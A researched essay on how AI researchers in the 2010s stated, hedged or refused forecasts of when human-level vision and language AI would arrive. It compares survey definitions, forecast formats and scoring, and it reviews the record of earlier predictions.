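# Timelines to human-level vision and language AI as stated by researchers in the 2010s: refusals, dates and outcomes

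## What "human-level AI" meant in the 2010s and how forecasts of it were stated

Human-level AI is a machine that does what people do with their minds about as well as they do. In the field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when a capability will arrive. Nobody had built human-level AI in the 2010s, and the researchers and founders who hoped to build it disagreed about how far off it was. Some gave a year, others gave a set of probabilities, and many declined to give a timeline.

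In 2011 Vicarious, a start-up that aimed to reach general intelligence through vision, said it needed five years to make a machine that recognised objects as well as a person. Four years later OpenAI (2015), then a new non-profit laboratory, wrote in its founding announcement that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". The next sentence begins "When it does", so the founders declined to give a date but did not doubt that it would happen. OpenAI was also referring to human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", whereas Vicarious had forecast a narrower milestone that an outsider can check.

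### Three names for the target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means one system able to learn and perform the wide range of mental tasks a person can. Its opposite is narrow AI, a program for a single task, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. AGI and human-level AI overlap so much that the terms are easy to swap, but "human-level" emphasizes how well AI performs, while "general" emphasizes the range of tasks a single system can do. A thousand separate programs, each as good as a person at its own job, would arguably be human-level AI but not AGI.

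Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll of four expert groups that they ran in 2012 and 2013. They thought the term "human-level" was elusive and likely to provoke resistance, and they avoided "AGI" because it would have tied the poll to a particular camp. They instead asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning any system able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they might have done better to specify "most".

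Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. In their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". A machine that handled three in five professions as well as an average practitioner would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but it would not meet Grace's if people were still better or cheaper at even one task. Using the same abbreviation for both definitions can lead to mistakes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to figures from a later survey that used Grace's.

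In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, Luke Muehlhauser tried to define the looser version precisely. His HLMI matches the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggested that someone interested in the job market might instead choose 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the skill of the 90th-percentile worker at any price. He complained that existing forecasts rarely included such an exact definition, so two experts who gave different dates may have had "radically different things" in mind.

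Forecasts depend a great deal on the share of human tasks that machines are required to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people were then paid to do. The median forecast (half the answers fall earlier, half later) gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% of tasks within 50 years.

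Grace and colleagues found a wider gap between two descriptions of what looks like the same event. Their 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every *task* within 45 years, but a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be fully automatable only within 122. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the gap again in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 50% dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. They do not know why. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupation question also followed questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and did not tell respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of the gap may therefore come from the questionnaire rather than the definitions, which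 makes Gruetzemacher's result the cleaner evidence.

A looser definition does not always produce an earlier date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a survey from late 2019 that required only "every or almost every task". The survey's 50% date was 2060, one year from the date Grace's stricter wording had produced in 2016. The samples differ, so the match is weak evidence. But Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training and the same data still reach very different dates after agreeing on the target.

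### Why vision and language seemed the places to start

According to Vicarious' *Attempting to Code the Human Brain* (2020), its two founders started from the senses because sight plays an early part in human development. One of them, Dileep George, made a bolder claim in Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*: "If an algorithm solves vision in general, it is not narrow AI". Presumably he meant that people need a good deal of knowledge about the world to make sense of an unfamiliar, half-hidden object, and that a machine that always managed it would need that knowledge too. The claim depends heavily on the words "in general", because a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories could do very well without such knowledge.

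One argument for linking language to human-level AI was that predicting text well requires understanding it. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next character in a text. Such a network can make some progress by learning simple associations, such as that "milk" often follows "cow". Beyond a certain point, they argued, any further gain "must result from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning". They also cited a more speculative claim, that perfect text compression would need an understanding equivalent to intelligence. (A program that predicts the next character well can store the text in less space.) The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, was an older link between language and machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom expected that any machine meeting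 their definition could very likely pass it.

### What machines could see and write around 2010 to 2012

The best record for vision comes from the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Every team trained its program on the same pictures, about 1.2 million in 1,000 categories according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and then ran it on the same held-out test images. A fixed test like this is called a benchmark. The organisers had given each image only one label, but a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so they allowed a program five guesses and counted a "top-5" error only if none matched the label. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) cites a human top-5 error rate of 5.1%, from a random sample of 1,500 test images.

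Machines were far from human-level image recognition in 2010. That year's winner of the ImageNet challenge, a team from NEC, had an error rate of 28.2%, and the 2011 winner, from Xerox, had 25.8%. Both teams used a statistical classifier with hand-designed features, which summarised edges, textures and similar properties as numbers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut the error rate to 16.4%. The runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, calls 2012 a "turning point", and by 2013 the vast majority of entrants had switched to the Toronto method.

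That method was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton describe it in their review *Deep learning* (2015). Each layer turns the output of the layer below into a more abstract description. Early layers might turn pixels into edges, and later ones might combine edges into parts and parts into objects. An untrained network guesses more or less at random. After each guess, a procedure called backpropagation calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would have reduced the error, and the program shifts each number slightly in that direction. The Toronto network had 60 million such numbers and started from raw colour values, with no hand-designed features.

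The Toronto entry was still a long way from human sight. When the contest also required a program to mark where the object was, it failed on 34.2% of images. According to the article *Helping robots see the big picture*, roboticists doubted that deep learning could enable machines to understand objects in three dimensions or learn new ones on the fly. Few people at the time thought that neural networks had settled how to reach human-level AI. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 39.6% of respondents selected neural networks and 47.9% selected cognitive science.

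Language was further behind. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained their 2011 network on roughly 100 megabytes of text for five days, using eight graphics processors. To their surprise, its output had a fair amount of correct grammar, along with plausible proper names and the occasional invented word such as "un-ameliary". They singled out its ability to close a bracket some 30 characters after opening it. The best compression programs with explicit knowledge of words still predicted text better than the network did.

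Older methods lasted longer in translation. As late as 2014, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, compared its network with a phrase-based system, which assembles a translation from short stretches of text taken from human translations. The phrase-based system scored 33.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. When the network re-ranked that system's 1,000 candidate translations, rather than producing its own, the score rose to 36.5, close to the previous best.

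Sutskever worked on all of these networks and saw the progress about as closely as anyone. In 2015 he co-signed the OpenAI announcement that gave no date.

### Five ways to answer "when?"

A researcher can respond to that question with a single date, a range, a lower bound, a distribution or a refusal. The examples below come from a fictional interview set in 2015.

| Form | Example | Right if | Wrong if |
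|---|---|---|---|
| Single date | "In 2025" | The machine arrives in 2025, or within a margin stated beforehand | It arrives in any other year, or never |
| Range | "Between 2025 and 2045" | It arrives inside the range | It arrives earlier, later or never |
| Lower bound | "Not before 2025" | 2025 begins without it | It arrives by the end of 2024 |
| Distribution | "30% by 2025, 55% by 2035, 80% by 2050" | Over many such forecasts, things with a stated chance of 30% happen about 30% of the time | The stated chances and the actual frequencies differ |
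| Refusal | "I can't say" | Nothing to score | Nothing to score |

A forecast that gives a single date is the easiest to check, provided the forecaster has said what would count as success. Even then, the exact wording matters. Vicarious's five years ran to 2016, so if it had succeeded in 2014, "within five years" would have been correct but "in five years" would have been off by two years.

A wider range is more likely to be right but less useful. Muehlhauser gave a 70% chance that HLMI would take between 10 and 120 years, and called even that estimate unstable. About three in ten ranges given at 70% should miss, so a single miss would not show that his estimate was wrong. He was more confident that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, a lower bound that could be tested in 2026. Someone who gives only a lower bound, such as "not before 2025", may expect HLMI in 2026 or in 2300.

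Nobody can score a refusal to give a date, though accompanying claims may be checkable. A speaker who won't name a year but says human-level AI will certainly arrive has still made a forecast, although no amount of waiting can prove it false.

A probability distribution is the most informative kind of forecast and the hardest for reporters to handle. To keep the sums short, suppose that our interviewee considers only four arrival years possible: 2025 (30%), 2035 (25%), 2050 (25%) and 2100 (20%).

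- The **mode**, the single likeliest year, is 2025.
- The **median**, the year by which the running total reaches 50%, is 2035 (30% + 25% = 55%).
- The **mean** weights each year by its chance: 0.30 × 2025 + 0.25 × 2035 + 0.25 × 2050 + 0.20 × 2100 = 2048.75, or about 2049.

All three fairly summarize one belief, but they span 24 years. If the interviewee moves the last 20% from 2100 to 2200, the mean rises to about 2069 while the median and mode stay the same. The same thing happens when researchers average across people. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and the median answer was 2040 but the mean was 2081. The form accepted no years in the past but any year up to 5000. It also had a box for "never", which seven people ticked at the 50% level and 28 at the 90% level. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both the median and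 the mean. A mean cannot include "never", but a median could have counted it as later than any date.

The way a survey asks for the distribution also affects the answers. It can fix the probability ("by what year is the chance 50%?") or fix the year ("what is the chance by 2035?"). Both questions are about the same distribution, so a consistent forecaster's answers should agree. In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

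Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Our interviewee's 55% by 2035 would score 0.20 if human-level AI arrives by then and 0.30 if it doesn't. A colleague who said 90% would score 0.01 or 0.81. We can't tell from one result which of them judges probabilities well, and human-level AI will arrive at most once. Forecasts of milestones give more results to score. In 2016, Grace and colleagues collected forecasts for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to translating languages, and expected those due within the decade to provide evidence about how reliable the individual experts were.

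## What founders and researchers said about dates, 2010 to 2019

For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs and asked them for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Most would give a year only anonymously. Two let him name them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor then at Google, said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. Ford let every interviewee revise the transcript before publication, so the refusals in the book are deliberate.

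Synced's *Vicarious.ai is Teaching Robots to See The World Like Humans* (2017) reports that Vicarious expected to reach AGI by 2040, and adds that few researchers were "audacious enough" to predict how or when it would happen. Shane Legg of DeepMind in London, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Elon Musk all named years or ranges of years during the decade, though not always for the same target. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collected the views of Kurzweil, Brooks and several other technologists, which ranged as widely as the title suggests.

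### OpenAI and AI's "surprising history"

When OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, its founders gave "AI's surprising history" as their reason for not saying when human-level AI would arrive. They pointed to chess and deep learning. In the early days, people thought that a program that mastered chess would show them how to build human-level intelligence, but the programs that eventually mastered it searched through a huge number of moves, a much less general method than people had hoped for. Deep learning began to produce the best results in several fields after researchers had explored it for decades.

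These surprises push a forecast in opposite directions. Chess showed that a machine can pass an impressive milestone and leave the goal almost as far away as before, while deep learning showed that an old and unfashionable method can suddenly start to work. Taking both lessons seriously leads to a wide range of possible years, some of them quite early. OpenAI did not publish such a range, but argued that a leading research institution should already exist when human-level AI comes within reach. That plan doesn't require a date, provided the institution is established in time.

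Leaving the date open was arguably bold at the time. In *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, MIT Technology Review's reporter described a week at the conference, where he found mostly new mathematics for improving existing methods. He did not think this was a reason to fear for humanity, and he thought even toddler-level intelligence would take much more than deep learning.

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *The OpenAI Mission* in 2019, on the day OpenAI set up a company to raise more capital. *The OpenAI Mission* defined AGI as automated systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That covers a smaller share of tasks than "virtually every intellectual task", the wording of the 2015 announcement they wrote with the rest of the team, but read literally it includes physical work. They wrote that AI had stalled several times in 60 years and many people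 had stopped expecting it to deliver. They said sustained progress since 2012 made it "reasonable to start taking AGI seriously", though it was "hard to know how far away it is".

Each of them added a personal note at the end. One had worked on deep learning for 16 years, so he must be Sutskever, and he wrote that AGI might become a reality "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime". That was the closest either came to a forecast. Nobody can score it, because "might" fits any outcome, but it does show that he saw a real chance of AGI in the next few decades.

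### LeCun and Bengio's hidden mountains

Yoshua Bengio, whom OpenAI had listed as an adviser, was blunter when Ford pressed him for a best guess: "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue." He would say only that it would not happen in the next few years.

He explained himself with an image that he credited to Yann LeCun. Researchers are climbing a hill, and while they climb they can't see past the top. As they near it, they notice the limits of their methods, and these appear as further hills behind the first. Learning to train deeper networks was one such climb. Nobody can count the hills that remain, so nobody can say how long the walk will take. (Geoffrey Hinton preferred to compare forecasting with driving in fog.)

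The image explains why being at the front of the field doesn't help much in predicting the date. It doesn't show that the date is far off, and Bengio did not claim that it did. In June 2019 he told Takahashi, in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, that the obstacles then in view might be the last, or that ten more big challenges might lie behind them. "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years," he said. He was probably expressing his uncertainty rather than giving a range, since he went on to say that it was impossible to know.

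Takahashi told Bengio about a DeepMind researcher who thought AGI was perhaps 20 or 30 years away, and Bengio asked, "How does he know?" Takahashi had asked the researcher the same question and got no answer. She also mentioned a Cambridge professor who called AGI an illusion from science fiction. Bengio disagreed, saying that the brain is a machine and that he saw no reason why people should fail to work out its principles. He was sure that human-level machines were possible, was less sure about "completely general intelligence", and would not give a date for either.

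He had reason to distrust his own forecasts, even in his speciality. In 2014 he was amazed by his group's results on captioning, in which a program describes a photograph. He said that if Ford had asked him a year earlier whether they could do that within a year, he would have answered no. He also described the advances in speech recognition, image recognition, translation and the board game Go as unexpected.

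LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was more willing to give numbers. In Castellanos (2017), *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching the Human Brain*, he spoke only of decades. A year later he told Ford that AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years, I'm not too sure", but agreed that it was inevitable.

His reasoning also implies a lower bound, although he did not state one. He thought machines most lacked a baby's ability to learn how the world works by watching it, for example that things fall or that an object still exists when something hides it. He guessed that it would probably take ten years for researchers to find a way to do this and for the discovery to have practical consequences. He thought this had to happen "way before" human-level AI, which would put AGI well after 2028. In a 2019 interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he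 said he could name the first two obstacles but did not know how many came after them.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017, said early in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years, with luck, people would have settled Mars and overcrowding there might become a serious problem, but that it wasn't productive to work on it yet. The interviewer, in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, pointed out that Ng had not answered the question, but had only explained why he personally was not working on such risks.

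Ng put the matter hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away and added "I don't know", according to excerpts in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports similar figures from a talk he gave two years later, but for machines becoming sentient, meaning able to feel. A machine could conceivably do any job without feeling anything, so the later figures are not a forecast of human-level AI.

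Ng's comparison with Mars was an argument about what deserves attention today, not a forecast. In 2015 he imagined the colony hundreds of years from now, and in 2018 he told Ford he hoped for one within a century, without suggesting that AGI had moved any closer. But his argument only works if AGI is remote, because if it were 15 years away, work on its dangers would be productive now. Someone who doesn't know the date can't rule out 15 years. Bengio's range of "ten years" to "100 years" included that possibility, while Ng's "hundreds" or "thousands" excluded it. A commenter in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* summarised Ng as believing both that human-level AI is "ridiculously far away" and that forecasts more than five years out are useless. If that summary is fair, the second belief undermines the first, which is itself a forecast more than five years out.

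Ng told Ford that people use the word "AI" both for programs that do one task and for AGI, so they see the enormous commercial progress in single-task programs and wrongly conclude that AGI is approaching just as fast. He himself saw no "specific progress toward AGI", apart from faster computers, more data and some very general advances. People could check this claim against the evidence as the field moved on. The language models of the following years owed much of their range to two of the exceptions he named, more computing power and more data, in the form of text.

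### Brooks's list of deadlines

Rodney Brooks once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. In 2017 he published the essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, and the next year he made related complaints to Ford.

Brooks thought people had come to expect the exponential growth of Moore's law everywhere, including from deep learning. Moore's law, the observation that chips keep packing in more components, held for decades because engineers could halve the size of a component and it would still carry the same information. Gordon Moore had warned that the law did not apply to things like power storage. Backpropagation, which deep learning uses, dates from the 1980s and needed about 30 years of work to succeed. In the meantime the field had written off perhaps 100 other ideas, and nobody had predicted which of them would take off.

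He also thought people underestimated how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product. In 1987 a car drove itself for ten miles on a motorway near Munich at over 55 miles an hour, but three decades later nobody could buy a self-driving car. He said the rule at his company, Rethink Robotics, was that it was too early to make a product of something unless it had been demonstrated in a laboratory 30 years earlier.

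The first argument supports uncertainty more than it supports late dates, because if nobody can tell which neglected idea will suddenly work, nobody can be confident that the right one will take until 2200, a year Brooks called "just a guess". The second argument does support late dates for products.

Unlike the others, Brooks also wrote down many checkable predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of them, on self-driving cars, on robotics and AI, and on spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He explains his abbreviations in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means that something will have happened by 2030, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which he equates with not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. None of the entries is AGI as such. The nearest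 is a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as well as a six-year-old understands humans, and he marked it NIML.

A few months after publishing his tables, he told Ford that predicting an AI future was "just a power game for isolated academics".

### A date for the milestone, none for the goal

Most of these people were willing to forecast nearer-term developments. Ng expected self-driving cars in geofenced areas (limited, carefully mapped routes) "possibly by the end of this year", which was 2018. He thought cars that could drive more generally might take several decades. Bengio, who called guessing a date for AGI useless, thought AI might cause large job losses over one decade or three. Brooks told Ford that "you can never expect breakthroughs", but then guaranteed that something new would replace deep learning as the field's driving force within ten years.

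A researcher could consistently date a milestone and refuse to date human-level AI. Ng sat on the board of Drive.ai, whose cars were already carrying passengers in Texas, and he knew roughly what obstacles remained before a wider service. Nobody had a comparable list of obstacles for human-level AI. Bengio's forecast about jobs did not depend on AGI, because he thought companies could cause much of the disruption with existing methods.

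Brooks's guarantee is harder to defend. He had just argued that nobody can foresee which ideas will succeed, yet he was certain that one of them would displace deep learning by 2028. Today's large language models are still deep learning in the sense he described to Ford, so the guarantee looks likely to fail.

The nearer forecasts are the only ones from these speakers that can be scored within a few years, but they are a weak test of the speaker's judgement about AGI. Ng could be exactly right about taxis in Arizona and still have no idea how many unsolved problems remain before human-level AI. OpenAI's chess example shows the same problem, because people reached that milestone and learned little about how far they were from the goal.

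### Brooks and LeCun in 2026

Brooks still makes dated predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) discussed what he had nearly got wrong and what he had missed eight years earlier, and added ten-year predictions on five subjects, including humanoid robots and large language models. He intends to report on these until 2037. In the summer he retired the long tables of 2018 without changing their original years, partly because few dates remained and partly because technology had gone "in different directions" than everyone had expected.

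| Milestone | Forecast of January 2018 | Brooks's verdict in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct: Waymo, the largest operator, can't expand that fast |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, and "much, much further away" |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Expensive product NET 2030 | "In real danger", because no laboratory has shown it |
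| AI with a continuous existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

Many of the predictions Brooks marks correct are lower bounds, which are easy to get right when the thing hasn't happened. He counts the elderly-care robot as a success, but also says that in 2018 he was "way too optimistic" that governments would fund the research it needed. Oddly, he seems to think "no earlier than 2030" is in danger for the household robot, although that bound is safer than ever if nobody has built one. He evidently thinks of some of these years as rough expectations as well as lower bounds, and by that standard several of his successes were too optimistic.

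He also grades his own predictions. Since about the start of 2025 he has allowed himself what he calls "hemming and hawing" when something resembles what he predicted but isn't what people had promised. His main example is Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers without a driver, although remote staff can give the cars instructions and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He agreed to count them anyway for the 50-city forecast, which made his prediction easier to refute. But he still lists as open his forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area, though a stricter judge might already have marked it wrong.

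Brooks is still skeptical about machines with anything like an animal's mind. A January 2026 column, *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026), quotes him as writing that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog "is so much harder than most people imagine".

LeCun's main argument has not changed much either. In 2018 he told Ford that people overrate language because they use it to discuss clever things. Orangutans have no language, he said, but they have a lot of common sense and good models of the world, so much of intelligence must have nothing to do with words. Language models have improved enormously since then. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a lunch interview from around the start of 2026, he calls them useful but fundamentally limited, because language constrains them. He is forecasting which method will fail, and he could prove right whether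 human-level AI arrives in ten years or a hundred.

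## Why many declined to name a date, and whether the reasons hold

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, is often asked when superintelligent AI, meaning machines that far exceed people, will arrive. He usually refuses to answer. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) says that such predictions have a long history of going wrong, that there is no clear threshold for machines to cross, and that nobody can predict a conceptual breakthrough. These reasons apply equally to human-level AI. Other researchers have given much the same reasons, and some also had to consider how journalists, funders and colleagues would interpret a date.

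### Nobody can count the missing breakthroughs

Geoffrey Hinton compares forecasting to looking into fog. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, that you can see clearly for one or two years and "beyond that you have no idea". He said that ten years ago you would never have predicted what is happening now, so nobody today can predict what will happen in ten years.

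Fog hides things more abruptly than distance alone does. On a clear night, a car's tail lights look a quarter as bright at twice the distance. Fog also removes the same fraction of the remaining light over each equal stretch of road. If half the light gets through 50 metres of fog, a quarter gets through 100 metres and only about a thousandth gets through 500. Drivers who can see the next 50 metres quite well may badly overestimate how much they can see further on.

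Hinton often forecasts more than two years ahead. In 2023 he said he had "suddenly switched" his view of whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. In April 2025 he put superintelligent AI 4 to 19 years away, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. Fortune (2026) reports that he now expects AI to outdo the world's best mathematicians within a decade and to have something like Einstein's ability within about 20 years. He once told the New York Times, as Fortune (2024) repeats, that his method is to take the difference between AI five years ago and AI now and "propagate it forwards". Using such a method is hard to reconcile with having no idea. Still, the far end of his 2025 range is almost five times the near end, which is roughly the uncertainty to expect from someone who can't see far ahead.

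Russell's example comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in the Times and later thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more. Russell says the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than 24 hours.

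I think "essentially solved" is too strong.

 

Szilard had the principle but knew of no element that would sustain the reaction, and physicists did not discover that uranium atoms split until the end of 1938. The atom bombs fell twelve years after the speech, as the NZ Herald notes in an interview with Russell. Only the probability that a well-informed physicist should have given to nuclear power changed overnight, and anyone who followed Szilard's reasoning had years of warning. The story is also a single case, which Russell chose because the expert was so badly wrong. But it is a good reply to the colleagues he was mainly arguing against, who said that superhuman AI was probably impossible.

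Russell thinks AI needs several major breakthroughs, which makes him "fairly confident" that there is some breathing space. In a Telegraph interview, reprinted by Gulf News as *Will AI rule the world?*, he said at least half a dozen significant steps remained. He added that they could happen overnight and that he knew prominent researchers who expected AI to take only five more years.

Even a rough count like that can be used to estimate a timeline. Suppose human-level AI needs six more breakthroughs, each taking ten years on average, with the same chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't already. If the breakthroughs must come one after another, all six take 60 years on average, with an 80% chance of taking between about 32 and 93 years. The chance of getting all six within ten years is less than one in a thousand. If researchers can work on all six at once, the average drops to about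 25 years and the chance of finishing within ten rises to about 6%.

The assumptions produce definite odds even though nobody could predict any one of those breakthroughs. But nobody knows that the number is six or that the average is ten years, so a careful forecaster would have to repeat the calculation with many different assumptions, which would widen the range further.

Some forecasters avoid counting breakthroughs by estimating how much computation a human brain does and extrapolating hardware progress to find when computers will match it. Muehlhauser gives this approach very little weight, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and most of the AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the bottleneck. Russell calls charts of these extrapolations meaningless, because a faster machine may just give the wrong answer more quickly.

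Muehlhauser thought the missing pieces were more useful for setting a lower bound. In 2016 the most general game-playing system could not beat all the games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, so someone who measured progress by games might reasonably say that human-level AI was at least 15 years off. He admitted that he had never seen anyone base such bounds on much more than gut feeling, and that his own confidence about the next ten years rested partly on the same kind of reasoning. Uncertainty about breakthroughs is therefore a very good reason not to name a year, but researchers can still give lower bounds and wide ranges.

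### Simon, Minsky and the AI winters

The early forecasts that people still quote look like this:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will be designing ever better machines around 1978 |
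| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine will far surpass any person around 1994, give or take ten years |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine will have average human intelligence in three to eight years |

None of these early predictions came true on time, including those by Simon and Minsky, who helped found the field, so a researcher in the 2010s had good reason not to add another. But Muehlhauser (2016), in a companion study to his review of timelines, tracked down many of the original statements and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the early hype.

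He doubts that Simon's 1960 sentence, which many writers date to 1965, was about human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical environments, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. The argument is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage explains who does what even when one side can do everything. Simon may have meant "any work" literally and still expected people to have jobs. Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, and did not expect them to be the better or cheaper choice for every task, which Grace's definition of HLMI requires.

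The evidence that Minsky predicted three to eight years is weaker still. The figure comes from a 1970 Life magazine article by Brad Darrach, who also reported that other researchers thought 15 years more realistic. Minsky vehemently denied making the prediction. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot exploring the moon, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said his view had been closer to that of John McCarthy, another founder of AI, who told a reporter that an intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years". Muehlhauser could not confirm that Minsky held this view in 1970, because the earliest record he found of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981.

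A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected computers to reach an adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). Most gave much more cautious forecasts than the famous quotations. But well over half chose a period that ended by 2022 without human-level AI, so the record does lean towards optimism, though less than the quotations suggest.

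The failures people remember most are the "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated a general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical report in 1973, around the time the US military's research agency was also cutting back. Historians disagree about how deep this first winter was, and Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". During the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs meant to capture a specialist's decision-making in a narrow field, but many proved inadequate. Russell's AI course at Berkeley, which he remembers having just 25 students in 1990, had more than 900 by 2019.

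Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, during the boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, worried that expectations were too high and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves. But these expectations were mostly about commercial products. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. The second winter can hardly have been a backlash against dates for human-level AI, because almost nobody was giving them.

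A researcher who feared another AI winter should therefore have been at least as wary of promising products within a few years as of giving odds on human-level AI. Yet many of those who spoke in the 2010s gave dates for self-driving cars but refused to give one for AGI.

Some forecasts have also been too late. Russell points out that some experts expected no machine to beat the world's best players at the board game Go until 2097, if ever, but DeepMind's program did it in 2016 and 2017. The long history of errors in both directions is a reason to give wider ranges. Forecasts have tended to be too optimistic, which is a reason to shift those ranges somewhat later, but it is hard to say how much later from a handful of forecasts, many made by the same few people.

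### Russell's two hours at Davos

At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell broke his own rule. The meeting was under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to anyone present, and as an extra precaution he began with "Strictly off the record." He suggested that, barring catastrophes, superintelligent AI would probably arrive in the lifetime of his children, who were still young and could expect to live a long time.

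Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published an article that named him, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about "sociopathic" robots that could overrun the human race within a generation. Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans*, published the same day, attributed to him the prediction that robots would overtake humans in "the near future".

He had meant about 80 years, which he considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's view. The news coverage dropped his "probably" and shortened a long human lifetime to a generation. A probability distribution might have been misreported too, since a reporter could quote only its earliest year.

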